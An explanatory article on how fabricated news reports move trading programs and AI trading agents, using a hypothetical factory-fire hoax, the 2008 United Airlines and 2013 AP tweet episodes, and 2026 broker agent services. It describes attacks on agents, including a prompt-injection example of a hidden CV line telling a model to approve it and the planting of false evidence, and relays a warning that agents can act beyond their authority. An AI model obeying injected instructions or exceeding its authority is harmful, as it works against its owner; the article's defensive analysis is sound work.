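# AI agents that profit from fabricated events other machines read

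## From a false report to an automatic trade

A false report is a published text that describes an event that did not happen. Its writer may have invented the event, misunderstood something, or repeated old news as if it were new. Many readers of published text are now programs. News analytics software scores each news item within milliseconds for its relevance to a company and its good or bad tone. Search assistants look up pages and summarise them. Trading agents use market data and news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. These programs are all machine readers, meaning that they take in published text and either act on it or pass on a score or summary. Someone who publishes a false report can influence these programs and may profit from what they do.

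A trading agent runs on a language model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as translating or summarising. The agent uses this model, which by itself only produces text, to pursue a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as able to plan, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and affect its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A trading agent affects its surroundings by placing orders in a brokerage account.

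Ordinary investors can now use trading agents. The US broker Robinhood let customers connect outside agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed (Wang and Saxena 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*). In September 2026, Robinhood announced trading agents for millions of its users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Fortune).

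### Five stages of one false report

Suppose shares in an invented company, Larkmoor Pumps, trade at $60 when a false report appears that an overnight fire has destroyed its only factory. A share's price is what buyers currently pay for it. The price rises when more people want to buy than to sell and falls when more want to sell, as the Nebraska investor-education site Make Cents Make Sense explains. A company without a factory earns less, so a real fire would give Larkmoor's shareholders a good reason to sell. The report goes through five stages: publication, collection by a feed, reading by a program, an order, and a correction.

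An agent can publish a false report with one post from a public account. The post gives a machine reader little more than a name, a time and a claim, and nothing in the wording can establish whether a factory really burned. Wang and Saxena point out that a made-up bulletin and a genuine first report of the same event share their grammar, vocabulary and structure, and differ only in whether they are true. A digital signature can prove who issued the text, but not that the fire happened.

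A feed then collects the post. Some feeds have more checks than others between the writer and the program. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which sells financial data as well as running the exchange, offers a commercial feed. LSEG's *News Services* describes real-time analytics on Reuters news and about 50 other sources, and LSEG's *Machine readable news and quantitative data factsheet* gives a delivery time of under 3 milliseconds for its fastest headlines. Reuters has editors, but other pipelines take in social media, investor forums and press-release sites, and Wang and Saxena assume that nobody filters this material for accuracy before it reaches a trading agent. After collection, the program has the words, the time they arrived and, if the feed has kept it, the name of the source, but no record of whether anybody called the factory to check.

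Different kinds of program read the post differently. News analytics software turns it into numbers. LSEG lists scores for sentiment, relevance to the company, novelty (how closely the item resembles earlier news) and volume (the number of recent mentions). The Larkmoor post would score as negative, relevant and new. None of these scores measures truth, and novelty and volume can mislead. An invented event has no earlier coverage, so it looks as new as a real scoop, and every account that copies the post adds a mention even if it has no independent evidence of the event.

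A trading agent takes in the words themselves, along with the state of the market. Wang and Saxena write it as a function:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is a snapshot of the market: the day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, the number of shares traded, and indicators that software calculates from them. The text x can mix news, social media posts and analysts' comments. The function returns an action α (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two price levels for closing the position later, tp to take a profit and sl to limit a loss. It has no input for whether x is true. An agent could catch a post claiming that Larkmoor's price had doubled yesterday by comparing x with m, but it can't catch the false report of a fire last night this way, because yesterday's prices hold no information about what happened after trading closed.

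Suppose the agent decides to sell its owner's 1,000 Larkmoor shares and sends a market order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, explains in *Understanding Order Types* that a market order trades at the best available price, generally at once, but with no guarantee of what that price will be. The price the agent gets depends on the stock's liquidity, which the SEC's *Liquidity or marketability* defines as how rapidly people can buy or sell the shares without substantially moving the price. Larkmoor is small and few buyers are waiting, so the first 500 shares sell at $60 and the other 500 at $56.

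Other programs receive the same post and sell too, and the price falls to $50. The fall triggers stop orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a chosen level. The SEC warns that a triggered stop order becomes a market order and can execute well away from that level. One shareholder who has never seen the post had set a stop order at $54, and it sells at $51.

By this point the post has caused a steep price fall, which appears in the agent's market data and looks like confirmation that something is wrong at Larkmoor. Price data alone cannot show whether the sellers had independent news or had all read the same post. Wang and Saxena argue that agents make this problem worse than it was among human traders, some of whom would have doubted the story and bought. Thousands of agents may draw on the same public feeds, process the text with the same few models and work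 under near-identical instructions, and so all trade in the same direction. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* relays a similar hypothetical scenario, in which a fake financial report sets off simultaneous selling by many trading agents. Wang and Saxena did not model how far the agents' own orders would move the price, so the size of the effect is an open question.

A stock index such as the S&P 500 tracks the performance of a particular "basket" of stocks (SEC, *Market indices*), so Larkmoor's troubles would barely move one. A false report about a whole country can move an index, as the hacked Associated Press tweet did in April 2013.

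An hour later Larkmoor denies the fire. Buyers return and the price climbs back to $60. A machine reader receives the denial as another text in its feed, and will connect it with the earlier post only if its designers made that possible. It can't check the denial any better than it could check the report of the fire, and companies with real troubles also issue denials. A correction doesn't by itself reverse a completed sale. The agent's owner has received $58,000 for shares that are worth $60,000 again, and the shareholder with the stop order is $9 a share worse off.

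Some of what they lost went to people who bought at the low prices, and some may have gone to short sellers. A short seller sells borrowed shares, expecting to replace them later at a lower price. In an example from the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, an investor sells borrowed shares at $60, buys replacements at $40 and keeps the $20 difference on each, less costs. If the price had risen to $80 instead, the investor would have lost $20 a share. The possible loss is unlimited because a share price has no ceiling.

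### Orders, false evidence and reading errors

The Larkmoor post caused damage because machines took it for news. A text can also harm a machine reader if the program follows instructions in it or misreads it. People who discuss "manipulated AI" often fail to distinguish these three cases.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction from its operator. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose software uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. Security specialists call this form indirect because the applicant does it without access to the software. It can work because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from its input.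 The recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV reach the model as one run of text, and the model enforces no boundary between them. A prompt injection aimed at Larkmoor's shareholders would address the agent directly and would not have to mention a fire or any other event. An agent that complied would be departing from its owner's instructions.

False evidence is a false report that changes an agent's decision because the agent treats it as true. It contains no instructions. Wang and Saxena call planting such reports "information injection" and place it on the data plane, the information an agent works from, rather than the control plane, the instructions it works under. The Larkmoor post is an example. The two planes can overlap, however. Wang and Saxena also count as false evidence a hand-picked set of indicators that comes with a direction to decide on those alone, which is at least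 partly an instruction.

A reading error can occur even when the text is accurate. If Larkmoor announces that its factory has escaped a fire next door, a crude scoring program may pick up the word "fire" and mark the announcement as bad news. Or a program may link Larkmoor to a story about a different company with a similar name. Writers can provoke these errors deliberately, but they also happen by accident.

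Reading errors, prompt injection and false evidence need different remedies. Better comprehension fixes reading errors. To counter prompt injection, developers can train models to prioritize an operator's instructions over apparent instructions in the data, and can search incoming text for hidden commands. David C expects these measures to reduce the problem but never eliminate it. None of these remedies addresses false evidence. The Larkmoor post contains no command for a filter to find, and an agent that understood the post perfectly would still sell.

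### Hoax, mistake or scheme

The programs would have received the same words and sold the same shares whoever wrote the post. It might have come from a vandal who hijacked an account to see what would happen, a local reporter who confused Larkmoor with another company on the same industrial estate, or a short seller who made it up for money.

The law distinguishes a deliberately false report from an honest mistake. Market manipulation means unlawfully influencing a price, for example by knowingly spreading false information, and a reporter who errs in good faith does not know the information is false. Short selling does not prove guilt either. The SEC notes that the vast majority of short sales are legal, and the prohibition covers those used to manipulate a price.

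Profiting from a false report also doesn't prove that a trader wrote it. A trader who doubted the story and bought Larkmoor at $51 made $9 a share from a falsehood someone else had published. Whoever writes a false report may earn nothing from it, because turning other people's automatic orders into money takes capital, access to a broker and fast execution. Wang and Saxena deliberately deny all of these to the attacker they study, who can only post. Evidence that someone moved a machine reader is therefore not evidence that they profited from the movement.

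### Acting wrongly within the rules

Suppose the owner had told the Larkmoor agent to sell on serious bad news, to trade only with the money in the account and to hold one position at a time. The agent would have complied with all three instructions. Its designers built it to treat news as evidence and act on it, so it also acts on plausible false news. In the words of Wang and Saxena, the agent goes wrong "without breaking any of its own rules". An overseer who checked its conduct against its instructions would find no violation. This is the central difficulty with false evidence, and making the agent follow its instructions more strictly would not remove it.

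Making the agent warier of dramatic posts can also lead it to dismiss true ones, because real fires produce dramatic posts too. Wang and Saxena argue that, to the extent that false and genuine reports read alike, a filter that uses only the text of each report cannot catch more of the false ones without also stopping more of the genuine ones. The share of genuine reports that a defence wrongly blocks or discounts is its false-positive rate. An agent that ignored every report of a factory fire would be safe from the Larkmoor post, but it would also keep its shares when a factory really was on fire. Waiting for confirmation can also forfeit the advantage in a piece of trading news, which Wang and Saxena estimate fades within seconds to minutes.

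A human trader who saw the post might have hesitated, looked for a second source, or been asleep. These delays gave some protection, though nobody designed them for that purpose. Delegating trades to an agent removes the delays, which are much of what the owner wanted to eliminate. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that agents carry heightened risks because their autonomy gives people less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

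Telling the false fire from a real one therefore requires evidence beyond the wording. That evidence could be provenance, the record of where a text came from, when, and what anyone has done to it since. It could also be corroboration, confirmation by independent sources, which ten copies of one post do not provide. An owner can also cap the number of shares an agent may sell based on a single unconfirmed item. A cap doesn't show whether the factory is standing, but with a limit of 100 shares, the Larkmoor agent would have sold all 100 at $60, and its owner could have bought them back at the same price an hour later.

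## How trading programs read the news

Trading programs acted on news for years before anyone gave a language model a brokerage account. The older programs trade on scores from news analytics software, whereas the agent that sold Larkmoor's shares read the text itself. *News-based trading strategies* (2018) describes the method as combining live market data with natural language processing (software that analyses ordinary text) to detect suitable announcements and trigger trades.

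### From headline to order

Suppose a newswire carries the headline "Larkmoor Pumps recalls 4,000 pumps after leaks; Corran Bank arranges loan". A machine-readable feed delivers it as a data record, with the text and the exact time of release in separate fields, so a program doesn't have to extract them from a web page.

The software then has to work out which companies the item concerns by finding names and linking each one to a traded share. Similar names can cause errors, as can subsidiaries that operate under their own names. Here it finds both Larkmoor and the bank, which is also invented.

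The software then scores each company for relevance and tone. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) describes the scores produced by RavenPack, a large news analytics company. Relevance runs from 0 to 100. A company gets 100 if the software can identify the type of event and the company plays an important part in it. If the software can't identify the article's type, a company named in the title gets between 90 and 100. A bank that only advises on another company's acquisition typically gets about 20. Tone also runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Suppose Larkmoor scores 100 for relevance and 28 for tone, and Corran Bank scores 20 and 54.

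The trading program compares these numbers with thresholds that its owner has chosen:

sell if relevance ≥ 90 and tone ≤ 35

Larkmoor meets both conditions, so the program sends an order to sell 300 shares. Corran Bank fails the relevance test, so the program does nothing. The threshold of 90 is realistic because RavenPack recommended it to clients, and von Beschwitz and colleagues found no price reaction to articles that scored below it. RavenPack delivered its scores about 300 milliseconds after Dow Jones released an article, before a person could have finished reading the headline.

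Thresholds make a program predictable, but they turn a small scoring error into a full-sized trade. With a tone score of 36, the program would have kept all 300 Larkmoor shares. If the software had attached the recall to Corran Bank, with a relevance of 95 and a tone of 28, the program would have sold the bank's shares, and no one could have detected the mistake from those two scores.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models

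The simplest way to score tone is to count the words in a text that appear on a list of good words and subtract those that appear on a list of bad words. The choice of lists matters a lot, because a word such as "liability" sounds bad in everyday English but appears on every balance sheet. Researchers long used a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists made for finance, which became a leading standard in industry and academia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*.

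Counting words doesn't account for their order, so a report that Larkmoor escaped a fire can score as bad news. It also doesn't account for who suffered the event, and a competitor's fire may be good news for Larkmoor. But anyone can check the score by looking up which words produced it.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label thousands of headlines as good, bad or neutral, and the program adjusts itself until its output matches their labels. With enough examples of narrow escapes, it can score "escapes fire" correctly. It is less reliable on events and phrasings that the examples didn't cover. The labels record only how a headline sounds to the person labelling it, not whether the event happened or whether the story is six years old.

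Language models take in much more of the context. A model can compare the 4,000 recalled pumps with Larkmoor's annual sales, if the article gives them, and can separate Larkmoor's bad news from the bank's routine business. It can produce a tone score for an older trading program or, in a trading agent, choose the trade itself. It can also compare a report with other information, such as the current share price, but only if someone supplies that information and the model uses it. Experiments are needed to show how trading agents handle fabricated news in practice.

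### Separating the score from the news

Prices move after important news whether or not software has scored it, so a fall after a bad headline doesn't show that the score caused any of it. To isolate the score's effect, von Beschwitz and colleagues needed equally important articles with different scores. They were able to find them because RavenPack had improved its own product.

RavenPack's high-speed service went live on 1 April 2009, and revised versions followed in 2011 and 2012. The later versions were better at identifying companies and scoring an article's relevance to them. RavenPack gave the researchers each version's scores for articles since February 2004. The researchers used the newest version's scores as their measure of an article's true relevance, and the older versions' scores to show what clients had received at the time.

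The main comparison covers 321,912 article-company pairs from April 2009 to September 2012, all rated relevant by the newest version of the software. The older software had flagged 314,570 of them as relevant at the time and missed the other 7,342. Flagged and missed articles moved prices by similar amounts over two minutes, so if prices moved faster after the flagged ones, the flag was the likely reason.

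The market reacted faster to flagged articles than to missed ones. The researchers treated the first five seconds as too short for a person to read an article and trade on it, and two minutes as long enough. On average, 13.2% of the price movement in those two minutes came in the first five seconds. That share was 1.3 percentage points higher for flagged articles, a relative increase of 10%. The equivalent share of trading volume was about 0.5 points higher, or 9% in relative terms. Prices also moved further in the direction of RavenPack's tone score, by an extra 0.45 basis points (0.0045%) in the first five seconds, or about a quarter of a cent on a $60 share.

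The researchers tested whether something unusual about the missed articles had slowed the reaction to them. They made the same comparisons using articles from before April 2009, when no client could have received the scores, and found only small differences, none of them statistically significant. This is good evidence that the scores themselves affected trading.

Liquidity got worse in the five seconds after a flagged article. Trades took place further from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices than after a missed article, and each dollar traded moved the price more. Von Beschwitz and colleagues attribute this to unequal information. Traders without the software know that others may already have acted on the news, so they become less willing to offer shares at the old price.

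The result most relevant to false reports comes from false alarms, which are articles that the older software flagged but the newest version rated as unimportant to the company. Prices at first reacted much as they did to relevant news, but they began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of the movement had gone after two minutes. In the statistical analysis, the price movement in the direction of the tone score over the first five seconds was about 0.5 basis points larger after the service went live. The reversal was about the same size but not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the small number of false alarms.

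When the study appeared in a journal in 2020, von Beschwitz and colleagues described these distortions as small and quickly corrected. That is fair for the errors they studied, but the same shouldn't be expected of false reports. The researchers attribute the correction to people reading the article and seeing that it hardly concerned the company. Someone who read the false report of Larkmoor's fire would find that it fully supported the score. The study also covers only one company's product, and its data end in 2012. The researchers expected the total effect of news-reading software to be much larger, since other firms sold similar scores and some traders built their own.

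Traders relied more on RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had predicted prices well over the previous six months. A rise of one standard deviation in that record increased the scores' effect on five-second price movements by 57% when the analysis used 12 industry groups, and by about 100% when it used 30. Relying on a source with a good record is sensible, but it also means that the source's next mistake has a larger effect on prices.

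The effect was strongest for press releases, which companies write about themselves. In 2018, von Beschwitz and colleagues pointed to press releases being timelier and easier for algorithms to interpret. In the 2020 version, they instead credited the software with being particularly good at discounting the releases' positive spin.

### Old news and test headlines

The share price of United Airlines took about a week to recover from a false report in September 2008, although no attacker was involved. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) traces the report to a *Chicago Tribune* article from December 2002 about the bankruptcy of United's parent company. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the old article apparently reached the list of most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. A Google News program found the page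 and indexed it. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company who was searching for recent bankruptcies found the article and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for financial professionals.

| Time on 8 September 2008 | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Previous session's close | $12.30 |
| About 10:53 | Employee sends the summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
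| 11:00 | Lowest point | $3.00 |
| About 11:03 | Headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | recovering |
| About 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg carries United's denial | halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | End of the session | $10.92 |

At its lowest price, United had lost about $1.2 billion in market value. Shares in four other large US airlines fell by between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest, although the article wasn't about them.

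The article apparently carried no date that tied it to 2002. According to NPR's David Schaper, the employee's firm insisted that the version it found through Google was dated 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman replied that the content clearly related to 2002. The text gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12, a discrepancy that a program could have caught by comparing the article with market data. A novelty score might well have made matters worse, because a six-year-old story doesn't resemble anything in last week's news.

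The evidence doesn't settle whether trading programs were to blame for the fall of almost $9 in a few minutes. Carvalho and colleagues studied prices, not who was selling. They cite work by Lei and Li, who found that traders that morning sent aggressive orders to several markets and traded more often, but not in larger amounts. This would fit either automated selling or people selling in a hurry. A program clearly failed to recognise the article's age, and then a person did too.

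The slow recovery is harder to explain than the fall. Carvalho and colleagues estimated where United's shares would have traded without the false report, using the S&P 500, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. Three sessions later the shares were still well below the estimate, and they did not reach it until the seventh day. The researchers tested several explanations, including lower liquidity and worries about the health of US banks (Lehman Brothers failed the following week), and found no evidence for any. A correction that everyone has seen may not restore the price at once, even when it removes the only reason for the fall.

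The second accident came from a newswire reputable enough for trading programs to rely on. Between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m. on 10 October 2017, Dow Jones sent out headlines saying that Google would buy Apple, then worth more than $800 billion, for $9 billion. Other headlines said that Steve Jobs, Apple's late co-founder, had suggested the deal in his will, and that Google "Says Yay", according to iMediaEthics' *Dow Jones posts fake news about Google buying Apple*. Dow Jones withdrew the items and said it had published them by accident during a technology test. A spokesman denied that anyone had hacked the company, IBTimes UK reported.

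Reports conflict on what happened to Apple's shares. The Apple news site 9to5Mac said they jumped briefly to $158, about 1.3% above their usual level of around $156. City A.M.'s *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* described them as "mostly unmoved", and Finextra's *Fake news* called any effect unclear. 9to5Mac thought algorithms had almost certainly caused the jump, since no person would believe the story, but it offered no trading records to support this.

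Such inferences warrant caution. City A.M. recalls that when the pound plunged in 2016, people at first blamed trading programs, which they suspected had reacted to a story about the French president's comments on Brexit. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, later found that this was not the case. People have also disputed whether programs started the fall after the hacked Associated Press tweet in 2013.

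The Dow Jones headlines show a limit of source authentication, regardless of their effect on the price. They came from the real publisher through its real feed, so a check of the sender would have passed them. Comparing the $9 billion offer with Apple's market value would have caught them, but that check works only for false reports that contain an absurd number.

### Writing for the software

Companies know that programs process what they publish, and some have changed how they write. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied the reports that US companies must file with the SEC. It estimated how much of a company's audience was machines by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched filings in batches too large for a person to read.

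Companies that expected more machine downloads of their filings produced filings that software could process more easily. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful link with readability. Trades also followed a new filing sooner when machine downloads were high, which suggests that at least some of the downloading programs informed trading decisions.

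This association could simply mean that modern, well-run companies attract machine readers and also format their documents neatly. Word choice is stronger evidence that managers were writing for software. Companies with many machine readers began to avoid the words on Loughran and McDonald's negative list after it came out in 2011, when managers could first know which words would count against them. The researchers found no such change for negative words in the Harvard dictionary, which had been public for years. The same companies also became warier of words that Loughran and McDonald had listed as signs of lawsuits or uncertainty. A second test with BERT, a language model available since 2018, also supported the link between machine readers and less negative wording.

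Managers also adapt how they speak. Those at companies with many machine readers sounded more positive and excited on conference calls, as measured by software that scores emotion in voices.

A company can improve the score that trading software gives its report while still describing a loss accurately, by replacing a negative word on the software's list with one that isn't listed. Anyone who trades on that score then has a rosier picture than the facts justify. Publishing a scoring method lets users check it, but it also helps people who write company reports choose words that will score well.

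Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that financial statements are easier to verify than the style of a text, so managers could have less freedom to make the figures look better than they are when machines read them. If they are right, managers will mostly embellish the prose instead, because a program has little to check it against.

### Brokers open accounts to AI agents

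For most of this history, the buyers of news analytics were hedge funds and other professional traders. In 2026 brokers began letting ordinary customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that links AI applications to outside tools and data.

The terms differ mainly in who approves a trade. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* sorts the services by whether an agent can only view an account, drafts orders for the customer to approve, or trades by itself in a separate account.

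Interactive Brokers connected Anthropic's Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts on 1 June, according to Finance Magnates, and holds each order from an agent in a review tab until the client approves it. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* lists Claude, ChatGPT and Grok as supported applications, and customers can add any other that uses the protocol. Customers log in through the broker's own screen, so the AI company never receives their password. The service isn't available in India or Japan. The broker doesn't guarantee that the information it provides through the service is accurate or complete.

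Robinhood gives agents more freedom. Quartz (2026) reported that when the service launched in May, customers could connect an agent to a dedicated account, separate from their main holdings, and let it trade shares without waiting for them. Robinhood planned to add options, cryptocurrency and futures later. The separate account limits the loss to the money the customer has put into it. eToro has a similar arrangement, with agent accounts starting at $200.

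Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened its accounts to agents in June, as PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026) reported. Customers' assistants can trade and make payments within limits the customers set. The German broker Scalable Capital followed with a service for analysing portfolios and initiating trades, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). That article also relays a warning from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, that agents can act beyond their authority. Charles Schwab has been more cautious. In October it described a limited trial in which traders could connect one AI model but the model could not move client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*.

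Far more people can use trading agents than do. Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, the technology publication The Information reported, or about one for every 400 of its 27.7 million customers. Most were experimenting, and some seemed to use the agents for research rather than trading. The count predates the launch of Robinhood's own agents in September, so it is a poor guide to today's number. It also doesn't measure how much money the agents control or how many of them trade on news.

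The choice of models is a concern even at this scale. Finance Magnates found that nine of the ten broker agents then trading live accounts ran on Claude. Wang and Saxena worry that agents built on the same few models will all sell at once, which could happen even if the agents use different brokers.

The approval rules matter more for a single false report. An Interactive Brokers customer whose agent reacted to the Larkmoor post would find a proposed sale in the review tab and could look for a second source before approving it. Customers who receive many sensible proposals may stop checking them, which would weaken this protection. A Robinhood customer would also get an alert on their phone, but only after the agent had sold the shares.

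## The hacked Associated Press tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, a tweet falsely reporting an attack on the White House pushed the main US share indexes down by about 1%, and they recovered within minutes. Hackers had stolen a password and posted the tweet from the real Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies reports to newspapers and broadcasters. They wrote that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama.

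Some programs probably traded on the false report, but the published evidence doesn't identify who placed the first orders, and people who knew the market well disagreed about whether programs placed them.

### Five minutes of trading

The tweet went out at 1:07:50 p.m. New York time, according to the Fortune article *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013). Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not react until 15 seconds later. *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (Silverstein, 2013) gives the minute-by-minute fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies.

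| Time in New York | Event | Dow |
|---|---|---|
| 1:07:50 | Hackers post the tweet | about 14,697 |
| About 1:08:05 | High-frequency trading firms begin to react | starting to fall |
| 1:10 | Lowest point | 14,548.58 |
| 1:12 | AP issues a formal denial | recovering |
| 1:13 | Fall over | close to its earlier level |
| About 1:23 | Twitter suspends the account | recovered |

These figures put the Dow's loss at almost 149 points, or 1%. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) gives a fall of 143 points, The Trade's *Don’t make a hash of it!* gives 145, and the Associated Press (2013) reported more than 150. The totals probably differ because reporters used different readings of a fast-moving index for the start and the low.

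Newsday (2013) reported that the S&P 500 fell 14 points, or 0.9%, to a low of 1,563.03, and that the drop and recovery took about five seconds. That timing doesn't fit the Dow's two-minute slide, because the S&P 500 includes the Dow's companies.

The tweet also affected the oil and bond markets. The price of crude oil fell and then rose again. The Associated Press reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds dipped as traders moved money into safer investments. Both share indexes had gained 1% by the end of the day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*.

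Journalists were already waiting at the White House for the daily briefing when the tweet appeared. The Washington Times (2013) reported that AP's White House reporter, Julie Pace, told them the account had been hacked. The president's spokesman, Jay Carney, said Obama was fine. AP's formal denial came at 1:12, about two minutes after the Dow had begun to rise, so it can't have started the recovery. Pace's warning may have done so, although accounts of it give no exact time. Traders may also have noticed that no other news organisation was reporting explosions at the White House, even though reporters were there.

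United Airlines' shares took about a week to recover after an old story about its bankruptcy resurfaced in 2008. A claim about the White House is much easier to check than one about an airline's finances, which may explain part of the difference in recovery time.

Twitter users meanwhile spread the tweet widely through retweets, all of them copies of one post. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reported about 4,000 retweets in the 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account, while R&D World reported the same number in under five minutes. WTKR (2013) relayed a lower count of at least 1,849.

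### What the $136 billion measures

News reports often put the damage at $136 billion. The figure comes from a brief fall in the total market value of the S&P 500's companies, which Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* put at $136.5 billion. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nobody took this money, and investors as a group did not lose it for good.

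Suppose Larkmoor Pumps has 10 million shares. When the false report of a fire pushed its price from $60 to $50, its market value fell by $100 million. But if only 20,000 shares traded during the fall, the sellers received at most $200,000 less than they would have at $60. Everyone else's shares lost value on paper and regained it an hour later.

WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gives a different estimate of $121 billion. If both estimates describe the same 14-point fall, this one implies that the 500 companies were worth $13.6 trillion and the other implies $15.4 trillion, so the people who calculated them must have used different prices or different totals.

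People who traded during those few minutes made real gains and losses, but the change in market value doesn't measure their size. In *Meltdown Moments*, Bart Chilton (2013), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), thought it likely that high-frequency traders had made money as prices fell and again as they rose, while others had lost money and been unable to get back in. Hunsader thought many people had been harmed, but each only slightly. High-frequency traders normally earn fractions of a penny per share from slower investors such as mutual funds, and this time they could take whole pennies. Both men were making informed guesses, and neither cited the accounts of actual traders.

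### Who or what sold first

Trading programs could certainly have received the tweet. According to Gandel, the technology company StreamBase had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009. Bloomberg had added tweets to its terminals earlier in 2013, and a spokeswoman confirmed that the fake one had appeared there, the Daily Maverick reported. But people also read those terminals, so the tweet's appearance there fits human selling just as well. Gandel could not establish whether the machine-readable feeds from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters carried tweets.

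The main source for the claim that a program started the selling is *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, a Wall Street Journal article from 6 May (Rogow, 2013). Rogow wrote that the program searched supposedly legitimate news sources for combinations of keywords and found one in the tweet. Programmers and traders told Rogow that the program might have belonged to a small firm. An executive at a software company said that testing a trading idea had once cost a million dollars but now cost about $10,000. If the firm had placed enough orders, its selling could have set off the larger high-frequency programs that follow price movements.

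Rogow treated the keyword program as established, but named no firm that ran it and quoted nobody who had seen its orders. Regulators had not identified the firm either. The article is good evidence that people in the business found this explanation plausible and that a small firm could run such a program, but weak evidence that such a program made the first trades.

Hunsader concluded the opposite, that humans had made the first trades, because of the 15-second delay. Most trading algorithms respond to new data within milliseconds, and most of those that read news wait for specific events, such as the monthly US jobs figures. A person can read a dozen words and send an order in 15 seconds.

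The delay is strong evidence against a program that read Twitter directly and immediately sold enough shares to stand out in market data. RavenPack was delivering its scores for Dow Jones articles in about 300 milliseconds, so a program with a comparable service for tweets could have sold more than 14 seconds earlier. The delay is much weaker evidence against slower programs, which might have waited for a certain number of retweets or received the tweet through a service that took several seconds to analyse it. A small firm's first orders could also have been indistinguishable from ordinary trades. Public market data give the time, price and size of each trade, but not whether a person or a program decided to make it.

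Richard Brown, who ran Thomson Reuters' automated news business, also thought people were probably responsible for the fall, telling The Trade that the tweet had reached millions of followers on several platforms. Brown said electronic trading had sped up both the fall and the recovery. Brown knew the technology well but, as a seller of news to trading programs, also had a commercial reason to attribute the fall to people.

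Rogow and Hunsader disagreed only about who started the selling, and both believed that programs following the price then joined in. Hunsader suspected that some of these programs had already detected the bad news and were set to leave the market once the price moved. By his count, 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds, a faster retreat than in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Such a sudden retreat is hard to explain by human trading alone.

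Like the stop order in the Larkmoor example, a program that follows prices can lose money from a false report it never received. If Hunsader was right, much of the automatic selling on 23 April came from programs that responded to other traders rather than to the tweet, so better reading software would not have protected them.

In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford argue that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make it difficult for outsiders to establish what caused the crash. They draw on commentators' accounts and take seriously two explanations of how the tweet could have led to trades, which The Wire's *Collidoscope* summarises. In one, software such as Dataminr, which analyses Twitter in real time, picked out the tweet and turned it into a signal for traders. In the other, trading algorithms scanned Twitter and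 acted on the tweet directly.

The tweet very likely caused the fall. Shares, oil and bond yields all moved just after it, in ways the report would have justified if true, and shares recovered within minutes as people exposed the report as false. Caution about the first trades is still justified, because it is uncertain how the tweet led to the first sale. Records that link each order to an account could narrow down the possibilities.

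Even regulators did not have ready access to all records of who actually owned and controlled futures accounts. A week after the crash, Gensler (2013), in *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler before the Technology Advisory Committee*, urged the CFTC to finish a rule that would give it this information.

### Firms that looked for confirmation

Some trading firms avoided the fall. Rogow reported that their programs read Twitter but compared a tweet with dozens of other variables before trading on it, including reports from other verified sources, where tweets came from, how they clustered, and movements in the wider market. When nothing confirmed the AP tweet, automatic "kill switches" stopped the programs from trading.

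This is the most encouraging evidence from the episode, because it comes from firms with real money at stake. But it is thin, because Rogow didn't name the firms, say how many there were, or report how often the same checks had stopped them from trading on genuine news.

A program that checked the tweet only against market movements and the number of retweets might have waited a few seconds and then sold near the bottom. Reports from other news organisations were a safer check, as long as they were not repeating AP.

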